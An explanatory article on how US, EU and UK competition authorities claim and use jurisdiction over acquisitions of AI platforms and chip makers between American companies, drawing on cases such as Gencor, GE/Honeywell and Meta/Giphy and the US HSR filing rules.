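# Antitrust review of AI model platform and AI hardware acquisitions when both companies are American: who has jurisdiction, and who uses it

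## How merger review works, and the three questions that decide whether it happens

Under merger control rules, a public authority examines an acquisition, usually before it closes, and can clear it, attach conditions or block it. Every jurisdiction runs its own system, so when one American company buys another, the deal may come before the US authorities, the European Commission, the competition authority of a single EU country and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). These authorities can reach different decisions. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes scrutiny of the deal in both the US and Europe.

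### Merger control and the law on abuse

Competition law includes merger control and also prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. To prove abuse, an authority has to show that the company dominates a market and that its conduct harms competition, and by then the harm has often begun. In the European Commission's WhatsApp case, for example, Meta had shut makers of rival AI chatbots out of the service. According to PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Raises Concerns Over Big Tech Control of AI* (2026), it then offered to let them in for a fee, which left the Commission to judge the new terms.

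An authority can intervene in a merger without showing dominance or misconduct. It compares the market it expects after the deal with the market it expects without the deal, and intervenes if the harm to competition is serious enough. The standard is a significant impediment to effective competition in the EU and a substantial lessening of competition in the UK. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation, explains in its preamble that a separate instrument was needed because the treaty's rules on cartels and abuse of dominance were "not sufficient to control all operations" that might distort competition.

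National authorities can still use the abuse rules as a fallback against a dominant company's acquisition that escaped merger review, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in its 2023 *Towercast* judgment. This is hard to do because, according to *AI and EU Merger Control*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, the deal must leave on the market only companies whose behaviour depends on the buyer.

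### The authorities and the course of a review

In the United States, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share merger review. Companies file with both agencies, which then settle which of them will take the case. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews deals in which the companies' sales exceed certain levels, and member states may not apply their own merger law to those deals unless the EU Merger Regulation allows it. National authorities handle smaller deals, so one deal may need filings in several countries. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers, and ministers have no part in its decisions outside a few public-interest cases, such as those about news media.

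Much of a review takes place before the official clock starts, so the statutory periods understate how long a deal takes. The Commission's deadlines are the same regardless of how hard the case is, and according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, it tends to move work into talks before the formal filing. In the UK these talks have averaged 65 working days, though the law firm Ashurst reports that the CMA has committed to keeping them to 40 in typical cases.

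In the EU, the buyer must file before it takes control and may not close until the Commission has cleared the deal, a rule known as the standstill obligation. If the companies close anyway, the deal's legal validity depends on the Commission's later decision, and the Commission can impose fines and order interim measures. In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also requires companies to wait 30 days after a complete filing, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a cash bid made directly to shareholders), according to the FTC.

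In the UK, by contrast, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets companies close a merger without notifying the CMA or getting its approval, although the largest digital companies, which the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", must report certain deals beforehand. Companies that close without approval take a risk, because the CMA can still investigate. According to *Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, CMA staff look for deals that nobody has notified. The CMA has four months after a publicly known deal closes, and sometimes longer, to send it to an in-depth inquiry. In the meantime it will normally order the buyer to stop merging the two businesses, and after the inquiry it can make the buyer sell the acquired business, as it did after Facebook had completed its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images.

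The first phase separates the harmless deals from the rest. The Commission has 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. According to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*, more than 90% of cases end in this phase, generally without remedies. According to Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, 3% of notified deals have gone on to an in-depth review. The American agency in charge has 30 days to decide whether to let the deal proceed or send each company a "second request" for internal documents and data. The CMA has 40 working days, and must normally open an in-depth inquiry if it finds a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition in a UK market.

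The European Commission's in-depth phase lasts 90 working days. It grows to 105 if the companies first offer remedies on or after the 55th day, and the two sides can agree on up to 20 more. If the Commission misses a deadline, the law treats the deal as cleared. The American in-depth review has no fixed length, because the second waiting period, typically another 30 days, begins only once both companies have "substantially complied" with the request for documents. In the UK, a group drawn from a panel of independent experts takes over at this stage and must find harm more likely than not, a higher standard of proof than in the first phase. The UK government proposed in January 2026 to replace the panel with committees of the CMA's board and confirmed the plan in May, with legislation to follow, according to The Global Legal Post.

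Regulators that find a problem can still approve a deal if the companies offer a remedy, such as selling a business or promising to keep a product open to rivals. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the remedy must remove the competition problem entirely. If no remedy is enough, the Commission can prohibit the deal itself, and the companies must go to the EU's General Court to challenge the decision. An American agency that wants to stop a deal from closing has to ask a federal court for an order. Without one, the companies may complete the deal when the waiting period ends. Some companies abandon their deals earlier, once they learn that a challenge is likely.

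### Three questions

Whether a merger review happens depends on three questions. Does the deal legally count as a merger? Is it connected closely enough to the authority's territory? If both are true, must the authority review the deal, or can it choose?

Buying all the shares in a company is plainly a merger, but AI companies often structure their deals in other ways. EU law requires a "concentration", meaning a lasting change in control, where control is the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business. The UK's definition of a merger is wider and can include a minority stake or a board seat if it gives the investor "material influence" over the target's commercial policy. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a developer of AI models, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Both the Commission and the CMA treated this as a merger.

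Under the EU Merger Regulation, a deal has the required connection with the EU if the companies have substantial operations there, wherever they are headquartered. The law measures those operations by turnover, which is a company's sales in its last financial year, net of rebates and value added tax. Turnover covers the whole group, including parents and sister companies, but excludes sales between group members. If a seller sells only one division, only that division's sales count on the seller's side.

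American companies can fall under European merger rules because the law assigns revenue to the place where the customer is. In its notice on jurisdiction, the European Commission (2008) gives the example of software that a company makes outside the EU and supplies to a customer in a member state, which counts as EU revenue. A Californian start-up with sales of €40 million, €12 million of which comes from customers in France and Germany, has an EU turnover of €12 million even if it has no office, employee or server in Europe.

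For physical goods such as chips, the place of delivery generally counts for more than the billing address. If a cloud company takes delivery of all its chips at a purchasing centre in Ireland and then distributes them among its own sites, the chip maker's turnover from those sales is all Irish. If the chips go straight to subsidiaries in five member states, the turnover is split among the five, whoever pays. This can matter because some EU thresholds depend on sales in at least three member states. Online sales are harder to locate, and the Commission concedes in the notice that a seller may find it hard to tell where its customer was when they made the contract.

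The question of duty or choice applies both to companies, which may have to file, and to authorities, which may have to review. Above the EU thresholds, the companies must notify the Commission and the Commission must decide. In the United States, the companies must file if the deal is large enough, but the agency may let the waiting period run out without acting. In the UK, most companies have no duty to file, and the CMA chooses which deals to examine. If its first-phase investigation finds a realistic prospect of harm, however, it must go on to a second phase, with narrow exceptions. Several EU countries have also given their authorities a call-in power, which lets them demand notification of a deal that meets none of the ordinary thresholds.

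A deal can pass one test and fail the next, as Microsoft's deal with Inflection did in the EU. The Commission concluded that the arrangement was a merger because Microsoft had acquired lasting control, but Inflection's turnover met neither the EU's thresholds nor any member state's. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/GRAIL* that a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. The member states then withdrew their requests, and the Commission never assessed whether the deal harmed competition.

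### The AI supply chain and the fear of foreclosure

The products that AI users see depend on a chain of others, starting with chips. The most important are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and so suit both training and running models. A Bloomberg report summarised by PYMNTS put Nvidia's estimated share of the GPU market above 80%. Chips need software, and Nvidia supplies its own proprietary tools, called CUDA. Developers who have built programs on CUDA find it harder to switch to another maker's chips. Other software divides work among the many chips in a data centre, including that of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that Nvidia also bought. Cloud companies rent out computing power, model developers use it to train models, and model platforms such as Hugging Face distribute the models to people who build applications. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition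 chief, said in March 2026 that her officials were looking at "the entire AI stack", down to the energy supply.

Each of Nvidia's two purchases joins different links of this chain. Competition lawyers call such deals vertical, or conglomerate if the products are related but neither is an input to the other. Deals between direct rivals are horizontal. Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was closer to horizontal, since Inflection had its own chatbot, but such deals are less common. An authority can begin reviewing a horizontal deal by adding up the companies' market shares. This doesn't help with a vertical deal, because a chip maker that buys a model platform still has the same share of the chip market.

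The concern in a vertical merger is foreclosure, meaning that the merged company may shut rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. A company that owned both chips and a platform could do this without banning rivals. It could have the platform's engineers tune models for its own chips first, let support for other makers' chips lag, or make its own hardware the default. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, former head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, on a similar concern about cloud computing, that a dominant provider could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or preferential access to computing power.

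Under the Commission's 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers, as summarised by PYMNTS, the Commission first examines whether the merged company would be able to foreclose rivals, then whether it would have an incentive to do so, and last whether competition would suffer as a result. The incentive depends on how much the company would gain and lose. Suppose a chipmaker buys a platform that earns €100 million a year, and makes a profit of €10,000 on each chip. Even if favouring its own chips cost the platform all of its revenue, the chipmaker would break even by selling 10,000 more chips a year. The smaller the platform's sales, the less the chipmaker has to lose and the stronger its incentive.

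The same example also shows the weak point in the theory. Foreclosure works only while it is mild enough, or hard enough to notice, that developers stay on the platform, because the platform's owner cannot steer developers who have left. Much of a case would therefore depend on the facts about how easily developers could move to another platform. In favour of such deals, WilmerHale points out that partnerships with large companies can give start-ups inputs they could not otherwise get, and that the hope of selling to a large buyer encourages people to found start-ups. The EU Merger Regulation allows the Commission to weigh likely efficiencies against the harm.

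The European Commission is rewriting its merger guidelines. The law firm Weil describes a draft that replaces the formal framework for vertical and conglomerate deals with a broader inquiry centred on foreclosure. The draft also covers what Chambers calls dynamic foreclosure, in which a company degrades rivals' access to future innovation or critical data, and entrenchment, in which an acquisition raises the barriers already protecting a dominant company. Consultation closed on 26 June 2026, and the Commission still described the review as ongoing in September.

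### Important targets with small sales

Turnover tests are based on the assumption that a business that matters to competition also sells a lot. This is a reasonable guess for much of the economy, and companies can easily check their turnover in their accounts. But it fits model platforms badly, because turnover is money from sales. A developer who downloads a model for free adds nothing to it, however much their work depends on the platform. A young company may also be worth buying for a product it has not yet sold, or because it might grow into a rival. Lawyers call a purchase that removes such a rival a killer acquisition.

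Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, according to Bologa, and Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times that. The main EU test requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, so Nvidia's size cannot make up for Hugging Face's shortfall.

Legislators have tried several ways around the problem. Germany and Austria have added thresholds based on the price of the deal, and other countries have introduced powers to call in deals below their thresholds. One large company can meet the UK's hybrid test, in force since January 2025, on its own if the other company has a link to the UK. The CMA counts the supply of goods or services to someone in the UK "for consideration or otherwise" as a link, which includes free services.

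## Why a company's nationality does not decide the matter

When a European authority reviews a merger between two American companies, it relies on the effects doctrine, which allows a state to apply its competition law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The European Commission may judge a contract that two companies sign in California, but it cannot send officials there to stop the deal from closing. American companies obey European merger decisions mainly because they want to keep doing business in Europe.

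### The effects doctrine

The doctrine comes from the United States. In 1909, the US Supreme Court held in *American Banana v. United Fruit* that the law of the country where a company acts decides whether the act is lawful, so American antitrust law did not cover conduct abroad. A federal appeals court departed from this view in 1945, in a case against Alcoa, the American aluminium producer. Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that had taken over most of Alcoa's foreign business, had joined European producers in a cartel that limited how much each could sell. Judge Learned Hand held that American law covered agreements that foreigners made abroad if the agreements were intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them.

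Other governments resented the United States applying its antitrust law to conduct abroad, and the United States later narrowed its approach. Under a 1982 statute, American antitrust law covers foreign conduct that does not involve imports only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the United States. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers argued that American courts should not hear the claims against them because British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court disagreed because British law did not require the conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. In *Empagran* (2004), the court held that buyers who had overpaid a vitamin cartel outside the United States could not sue in American courts over harm unrelated to the cartel's effect on American buyers.

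European courts began with a narrower rule. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that European Community (now EU) law applied to foreign producers that had made a price agreement outside the Community, because they implemented it by selling to customers inside the Community. This "implementation test" suits cartels, which are agreements about sales. It is harder to apply to mergers, which companies carry out by transferring shares, often entirely abroad.

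### Gencor and harm that has not happened yet

In the leading EU case on foreign mergers, Gencor, a South African mining group, and Lonrho, an English conglomerate with platinum mines in South Africa, agreed in 1995 to combine their platinum businesses. The South African Competition Board saw no problem with the merger, but the European Commission prohibited it in April 1996 because it expected the combined business and its largest rival, Amplats, to dominate the world market together. Gencor asked the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the decision.

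In *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), Gencor argued that the EU's merger rules could not cover its deal because the mines were in South Africa. The Court of First Instance held that the rules did apply, because their thresholds are based on turnover, so the link with the Community is sales rather than production. Each company sold more than 250 million ECU a year there (the ECU was the unit of account that preceded the euro). The Commission also argued that Gencor had accepted its authority by notifying the deal, but the court rejected this because companies notify under threat of severe fines, so notification does not show consent.

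The court then held that international law lets a state apply its merger rules to a foreign deal if the deal will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect on the state's territory. Lawyers call this the qualified effects test.

Gencor's best argument was that no harm had happened and perhaps none ever would. The Commission expected the dominant pair to emerge only in the "medium term", once Russia had used up its stocks of platinum, and any price rise would then depend on what the two companies chose to do. The court distinguished abusing a powerful position from creating one. By cutting the number of South African suppliers from three to two, the merger would have created conditions in which abuses were "not only possible but economically rational". The court treated that change in the market as the immediate effect. An authority can therefore review a merger without waiting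 for a price rise or predicting its date.

Gencor pointed out that western Europe bought only about a fifth of the world's platinum and rhodium, while Japan bought around half. The court thought a fifth was enough for the effect to be substantial. It added that the merger would affect more than the merging companies' own sales, because Amplats, with roughly 35% to 50% of sales in the region, would have shared in the new market power. The Community could protect its own market even if other parts of the world might suffer more. The effect was foreseeable because the Community was part of the world market that the merged company and Amplats would have dominated.

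The court found that the effect was substantial by relying on its conclusion, later in the same judgment, that the Commission had proved the harm to competition. The qualified effects test therefore gives companies little protection of its own, because an authority that can prove serious harm in its own market will usually have proved its jurisdiction as well.

As the competition law blog Competition Bulletin (2017) points out, the EU's highest court did not recognise the qualified effects test until 2017, in a case about abuse of dominance. Intel, the American chip maker, had made agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo as part of a strategy to keep laptops with chips from Intel's rival AMD off the market. Intel argued that implementation was the only valid test, and that agreements about chips for delivery in China had negligible effects in Europe. The court upheld the qualified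 effects test and held that probable effects are enough to make harm foreseeable. It also allowed the Commission to assess Intel's conduct as a whole, because otherwise a company could divide a worldwide strategy into parts that each escaped EU law. Intel won its appeal on other grounds, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

Together, the two judgments cover a deal whose harm is only predicted. Suppose an American cloud company buys an American model platform that many European developers use. The buyer has a reason to favour its own cloud service from the day the deal closes, and under *Gencor* that can count as an immediate effect even if users notice nothing for a year. The effect is substantial if enough European developers and rival cloud companies depend on the platform. It is foreseeable if the evidence makes harm probable.

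However, the qualified effects test only limits the Commission's power to review a deal. The deal must first meet the EU's turnover thresholds or reach the Commission through a valid referral, and Microsoft's deal with Inflection did neither.

### Boeing and General Electric

The Commission argued in *Gencor* that it had some authority simply because Lonrho was an English company. By the time of the judgment, the Commission had already intervened in a merger with no European party.

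In December 1996 Boeing, the largest maker of passenger jets, agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, the other American maker, for about $14 billion. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 1 July 1997, by four votes to one. It judged that airlines no longer seriously considered McDonnell Douglas for new aircraft, so the merger would remove little competition. The European Commission started from Boeing's existing strength. Boeing had about 64% of the world market for large commercial jets, against 30% for Airbus, the European maker, and 6% for McDonnell Douglas. The Commission was also concerned about contracts in which American Airlines, Delta and Continental had promised to buy only from Boeing for 20 years.

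The Commission cleared the deal on 30 July 1997, after Boeing made several commitments and the US government signaled that a prohibition might lead to a trade dispute. Boeing agreed not to enforce the exclusivity terms and, with narrow exceptions, to sign no new ones for ten years. It also agreed to keep McDonnell Douglas's commercial aircraft business in a separate company for ten years and to license some patents from government-funded research to rivals. The FTC had also called the exclusive contracts potentially troubling, so the two authorities disagreed less about the facts than about whether to address the contracts through the merger review.

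The European Commission prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, worth about $42 billion, on 3 July 2001, although both companies were American and the US Department of Justice had accepted the deal in May. The Department's conditions were that the companies sell Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and let another firm service some of its small engines. General Electric made jet engines and owned a large aircraft leasing business, and Honeywell made avionics, other aircraft parts and smaller engines. The Commission mainly feared that the merged company would sell engines and other parts together at discounts that more specialised rivals could not match, and would eventually drive them out. American officials saw such discounts as a benefit to customers.

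The companies abandoned the merger, and General Electric challenged the decision in court. In December 2005 the Court of First Instance upheld the prohibition, but on a much narrower basis. It agreed with the Commission about the markets where the companies competed directly: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets, and small marine gas turbines. That was enough to justify blocking the whole deal. The court found that the Commission had not proved its bundling theory, because it had shown only that the merged company could bundle its products, not that it probably would. The Commission had also failed to consider whether the law against abuse of dominance would deter some of the conduct it feared.

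The General Electric judgment left the Commission's jurisdiction over American mergers intact. The court rejected the part of the Commission's decision about products that do not compete with each other, which made cases of that kind harder to prove. AI deals usually involve such products.

### How an order reaches a company abroad

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover if it closes a deal without clearance or defies a prohibition, and can add daily penalties until the company complies. Because the cap depends on worldwide turnover, keeping its European business small does little to lower a company's maximum fine. A group with €100 billion in annual sales, including €5 billion in the EU, faces a maximum fine of €10 billion, twice its annual EU sales.

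Companies seldom close a deal without the important clearances, because they usually agree not to. Gencor and Lonrho's contract required the European Commission's approval by 30 June 1996. After the Commission prohibited the merger, Lonrho told Gencor that it did not intend to extend the deadline, so Gencor had no deal whatever the court decided.

The UK lets most companies complete a deal before the CMA clears it, so the CMA depends more on orders. Under section 86 of the Enterprise Act 2002, an order can govern a person's conduct outside the UK only if that person is a UK national, a company incorporated in the UK, or carries on business there. The Court of Appeal considered what it means to carry on business in the UK in *Akzo Nobel N.V. v Competition Commission* (2014). Akzo Nobel, a Dutch paint and chemicals group, already owned 49% of the Italian company Metlac Holding and wanted to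 buy the rest. Both groups supplied coatings for drinks cans in the UK. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's two predecessors, decided to prohibit the purchase. It had never tried to use such an order against a foreign company's conduct abroad.

Akzo Nobel argued that its British subsidiaries did business in the UK and that the Dutch parent only supervised them from abroad. The court asked whether someone was carrying on a business at least partly in the UK, and whether the company in question was involved enough to be carrying on that business, alone or with others. It answered yes to both because Akzo Nobel's executive committee in the Netherlands took the strategic and operational decisions for the whole group. Lord Justice Briggs compared the parent to a partner who manages a British firm without ever entering the country. He reasoned that if such a partner did not count as carrying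 on the business, modern communications would make it effortless to evade the law.

The Court of Appeal also set limits on this. A parent that merely votes its shares and leaves all management to the subsidiary's directors does not carry on the subsidiary's business. A foreign company that only supplies goods to a British company does not carry on that company's business either. American technology groups that run their products from headquarters would struggle to rely on the first limit. Showing that their British business had nothing to do with the merger would not help them, because the law does not require a connection.

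This test is separate from whether the CMA may review a merger. The target needs no income or staff in the UK, as long as the CMA can reach the buyer.

### Meta and Giphy

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, completed its $315 million purchase of Giphy, a searchable library of GIFs, on 15 May 2020. Both companies were American, and all of Giphy's 2019 revenue came from the United States, according to the report in which the CMA set out its final decision, *Completed acquisition by Facebook, Inc ... of Giphy, Inc* (2022). But people in the UK used Giphy for free, and the CMA based its jurisdiction on the two companies' combined share of GIF searches by UK users, which it put at between 50% and 60%. In its *Facebook GIPHY Summary of Final Report* (2021), which accompanied its first decision, the CMA acknowledged that both companies were American but said that the important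 question was the merger's possible impact on competition in the UK.

On 9 June 2020, less than a month after the deal closed, the CMA served an initial enforcement order, its standard order to keep merging businesses separate. The CMA's *Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) / Giphy, Inc merger inquiry* lists the four companies bound by the order: Facebook, the subsidiary it had set up for the purchase, Facebook UK Limited and Giphy. Within two months the CMA had also directed them to appoint a monitoring trustee and a manager for the separated business.

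Facebook asked for exemptions covering much of its own business. When it did not get them, it went to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to CMA decisions, and then to the Court of Appeal. According to the Court of Appeal's *Facebook judgment Summary*, Facebook complained that the order froze hundreds of its businesses and more than 50,000 employees worldwide to protect an investigation into one input to some of its services. Facebook lost in both courts. City A.M.'s *Facebook loses appeal over investigation into Giphy takeover* reports that the judges held in May 2021 that the CMA had been entitled to make an order affecting Facebook's own business, and that Facebook had caused its own difficulty by refusing to answer questions the CMA needed answered to consider the exemptions.

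In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for deliberately leaving required information out of its compliance reports and £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. It imposed a second penalty in February 2022. UK law allows a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover for such a breach, which would have been over £3 billion based on Facebook's 2020 revenue of about £67 billion. The October fines totalled £50.5 million, less than 0.1% of that revenue but nearly a fifth of what Facebook had paid for Giphy.

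The CMA first ordered Meta to sell Giphy on 30 November 2021. It found that Meta could deny TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat access to Giphy's library, or demand more data about their users in return for it. It also found that the deal had removed a possible competitor in advertising. Giphy had been selling promoted GIFs to brands in the United States and was considering expanding to other countries, including the UK, until Meta ended the service as part of the takeover. So much of the harm the CMA expected in the UK was the loss of a service that Giphy had not yet offered there.

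Meta appealed, and in June 2022 the Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed every ground except part of one. It accepted the CMA's analysis of the harm and choice of remedy, but found that the CMA had failed to consult Meta properly because it had blacked out other companies' confidential information in its findings. The tribunal therefore quashed the decision and sent the case back to the CMA. After a three-month review, in which Meta's lawyers saw the full text, the CMA (2022) reached the same conclusion and again ordered a sale.

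Shutterstock, a stock-image company, completed its purchase of Giphy from Meta on 23 June 2023. The price was $53 million in net cash, before adjustments for Giphy's cash, debts and working capital, according to a securities filing by Shutterstock (2023). This was about 83% less than Meta had paid three years earlier. Meta caused some of the loss itself by shutting down Giphy's advertising sales and choosing not to take on the revenue team. The forced sale was the first time a competition authority had made one of the largest technology companies undo an acquisition. Meta, Giphy and Shutterstock were all American.

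### Should one authority decide for everyone?

Giphy was a single worldwide service, so the British order also made Meta give it up in the United States, where no authority had challenged the deal. If several authorities can each block a merger, the strictest one decides for the rest. If ten authorities review a harmless deal, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 18%. Authorities share evidence and reasoning, so the real figure is probably lower, but each added reviewer can only raise the risk.

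Meta and Giphy told the CMA that reviewing the deal at all was "exorbitant" and would make the UK's merger rules unpredictable. Others warned of the effect on investment in the UK. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *If the UK CMA Were an Emoji* (2023) also found Giphy's link to the UK less clear than Facebook's, because Giphy had no revenue there.

The usual reply is that each state protects its own customers, and that an authority that clears a merger has checked only for harm in its own market. In *Gencor*, the Commission compared the platinum merger to an export cartel, in which companies from one country agree to charge foreigners more. South Africa used little platinum, so its authorities had little reason to object to higher prices for buyers elsewhere. If only the home authority could review a merger, exporting countries could approve deals that harm foreign customers.

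This reply is weaker when customers in the home country would suffer too. American airlines bought the same engines and avionics as European ones, so the Department of Justice had good reason to care about harm from General Electric's merger with Honeywell. It reached a different view from the European Commission because it read the evidence differently. Even so, giving the home authority the last word would only change which authority's mistakes bind everyone. American courts do not apply such a rule to foreign companies either. The reinsurers in *Hartford Fire* had to defend themselves in the United States even though their conduct was lawful at home.

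Authorities can reduce the conflict by choosing a narrower remedy. A promise to supply rivals on fair terms can be limited to customers in one region, but an owner cannot sell only the British part of a GIF library. Comity, the courtesy that states owe one another's laws and interests, therefore matters most when an authority chooses a remedy. In an earlier case about two American travel-technology companies, Sabre and Farelogix, the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that Parliament had dealt with comity when it wrote a territorial link into the UK's tests, so the CMA either has jurisdiction or does not. In the Meta case, the tribunal had no doubt about jurisdiction but said the CMA should be "at least conscious of the international dimension". Monckton Chambers' *Meta v CMA*, a barristers' summary, describes this as a duty to consider whether intervention is consistent with comity. The CMA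 took the international dimension into account when it chose the remedy, but still ordered the sale of the whole company.

In practice, few authorities could do what the CMA did. A company can threaten to leave a small market rather than give up a worldwide deal. That threat is much less credible against the EU or the UK, where the largest technology companies earn too much to leave.

### Cooperation and local nexus

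Under a 1991 agreement on competition enforcement, the EU and the United States tell each other when a case may affect the other's important interests, and take those interests into account when deciding whether and how to act. In the Boeing case, the US government told the Commission in July 1997 that prohibiting the merger could harm American defence interests. The Commission replied that it had taken this into account as far as EU law allowed, and confined its action to the civil side of the merger.

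Most cooperation between American and European authorities is routine. They adopted best practices for merger cases in 2002 and revised them in 2011. They try to align their timetables, compare evidence and avoid conflicting remedies. Neither side may share a company's confidential documents without the company's consent, so merging companies normally sign waivers. Cooperation can prevent accidental conflicts, such as two authorities demanding the sale of different businesses to solve the same problem, but it cannot settle a real disagreement, because each side keeps its power to decide. American and European officials worked closely together on the General Electric and Honeywell merger but still reached opposite results.

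The International Competition Network, a network of competition authorities, tries to limit the number of authorities that review a deal. In its recommended practices on merger notification, it advises authorities to claim jurisdiction only over deals with a material local nexus, meaning a real link with their territory. At least two of the companies, or the target alone, should have significant local activity, such as sales or assets. The buyer's local business alone should not be enough, because a large multinational would then have to file almost everywhere each time it bought a small company abroad.

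The practices are not binding. They favour measures that companies can calculate objectively, which in most industries means sales and assets. The main EU threshold fits this preference because it tests the sales of at least two companies. Free services are harder to assess this way. Giphy had no sales or staff in the UK, but British users searched its library constantly. Whether that is a material link to the UK depends on whether the law counts users or revenue.

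## The United States: what two American companies must file at home

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to report large acquisitions to the FTC and the Justice Department and to wait before closing them. Whether a deal must be reported depends mainly on its price, so the Act can cover the purchase of a start-up that gives its product away if the price is high enough.

### Which deals companies must report

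Unless an exemption applies, companies must file if their deal meets three tests, according to the FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021). The commerce test requires a link to American commerce, which nearly every deal has. The size-of-transaction test sets a minimum value, which rises with gross national product and has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. The minimum in force when the deal closes applies, even if the companies filed earlier.

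The size-of-person test applies only to deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million. According to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* (2026), one side generally needs sales or assets of at least $267.8 million, and the other at least $26.8 million. A target that manufactures nothing normally needs $26.8 million in assets, because its sales count only if they reach $267.8 million.

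If a large cloud company pays $400 million for a software start-up with $40 million in annual sales and $15 million in assets, neither company has to file. If the start-up had recently raised $50 million from investors and still had the money in the bank, both would have to file.

When a deal is worth more than $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't affect whether they must file in the United States. Nvidia agreed to pay about 24 times that amount for Hugging Face, so the platform's modest revenue makes no difference, though it matters a great deal under the EU's main test. The filing fee rises with the price, from $35,000 to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more.

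Some deals that meet the tests are exempt. One exemption covers foreign companies and foreign assets with few American sales, but it seldom applies to the purchase of an American company. Companies reported 2,575 transactions in the 12 months to November 2026, according to preliminary figures compiled by Robinson (2026) in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*.

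### The waiting period and the second request

The two agencies usually decide which of them will investigate based on which has more experience with the industry. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that they had divided their AI inquiries, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. The Justice Department's inquiry into the Hugging Face deal fits that division.

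The agency in charge can send a second request during the first 30 days. The FTC has estimated that a second request costs $4.3 million on average and adds 7.9 months to the review, according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*. Much of that time depends on the companies, because the second waiting period starts only when they have handed over what the agency asked for.

The agency often takes longer than the second 30 days as well. On 2 December 2026 the FTC and several states sued to block the uniform supplier Cintas from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests. Companies commonly sign timing agreements, in which they promise to wait longer before closing than the Act requires, because an agency that is running out of time can sue.

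In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a new model timing agreement and a "targeted" second request. Lawyers at Paul Weiss took this as a friendlier stance towards business in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. The FTC had not followed by August, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FTC Not on Board with DOJ Second Request Revision* (2026). The review a company faces may therefore depend partly on which agency takes the case.

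Companies that break the filing rules face civil penalties. A proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR for alleged violations is before a court.

### The filing form

The first waiting period is short, so what companies put in the first filing matters. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form that required companies to describe, among other things, where their products overlapped and how they supplied each other or each other's rivals. The supply descriptions are especially useful for vertical deals, where adding up market shares reveals little.

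The US Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations challenged the new form, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck it down. The judge found that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits bore a rational relationship to its costs. The FTC estimated that the form would cost companies about $139 million for a year's 3,514 filings, or roughly $40,000 each. It had argued that better information at the start would spare harmless deals a second request. At $4.3 million per request, the form would have to prevent about 32 requests a year to cover its cost. That calculation leaves out the months saved and any harmful mergers the agencies would otherwise have missed.

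An appeals court refused in March to keep the new form in force during the appeal. Since then the agencies have accepted the old form, though companies may still use the new one, as the FTC announced that month. In May the court paused the appeal at the FTC's request. The FTC told the court that it aimed to publish any proposal for a revised form by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The old form could stay in use until 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*.

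For now, a chip maker that buys a model platform does not have to explain in its filing how the platform's other hardware partners depend on it. The agency can still ask about this informally during the first 30 days or send a second request.

### Section 7 and the courts

The HSR Act governs only notice and timing. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which dates from 1914, determines whether a merger is unlawful. It prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly in any part of the country.

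Section 7 applies to deals of any size. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the agencies routinely review deals below the filing threshold and often challenge them. They can also sue after a deal has closed, even if the companies filed and the waiting period ran out. But by then the buyer may have merged the staff, dropped products and shared secrets, and a court can't easily reverse those changes.

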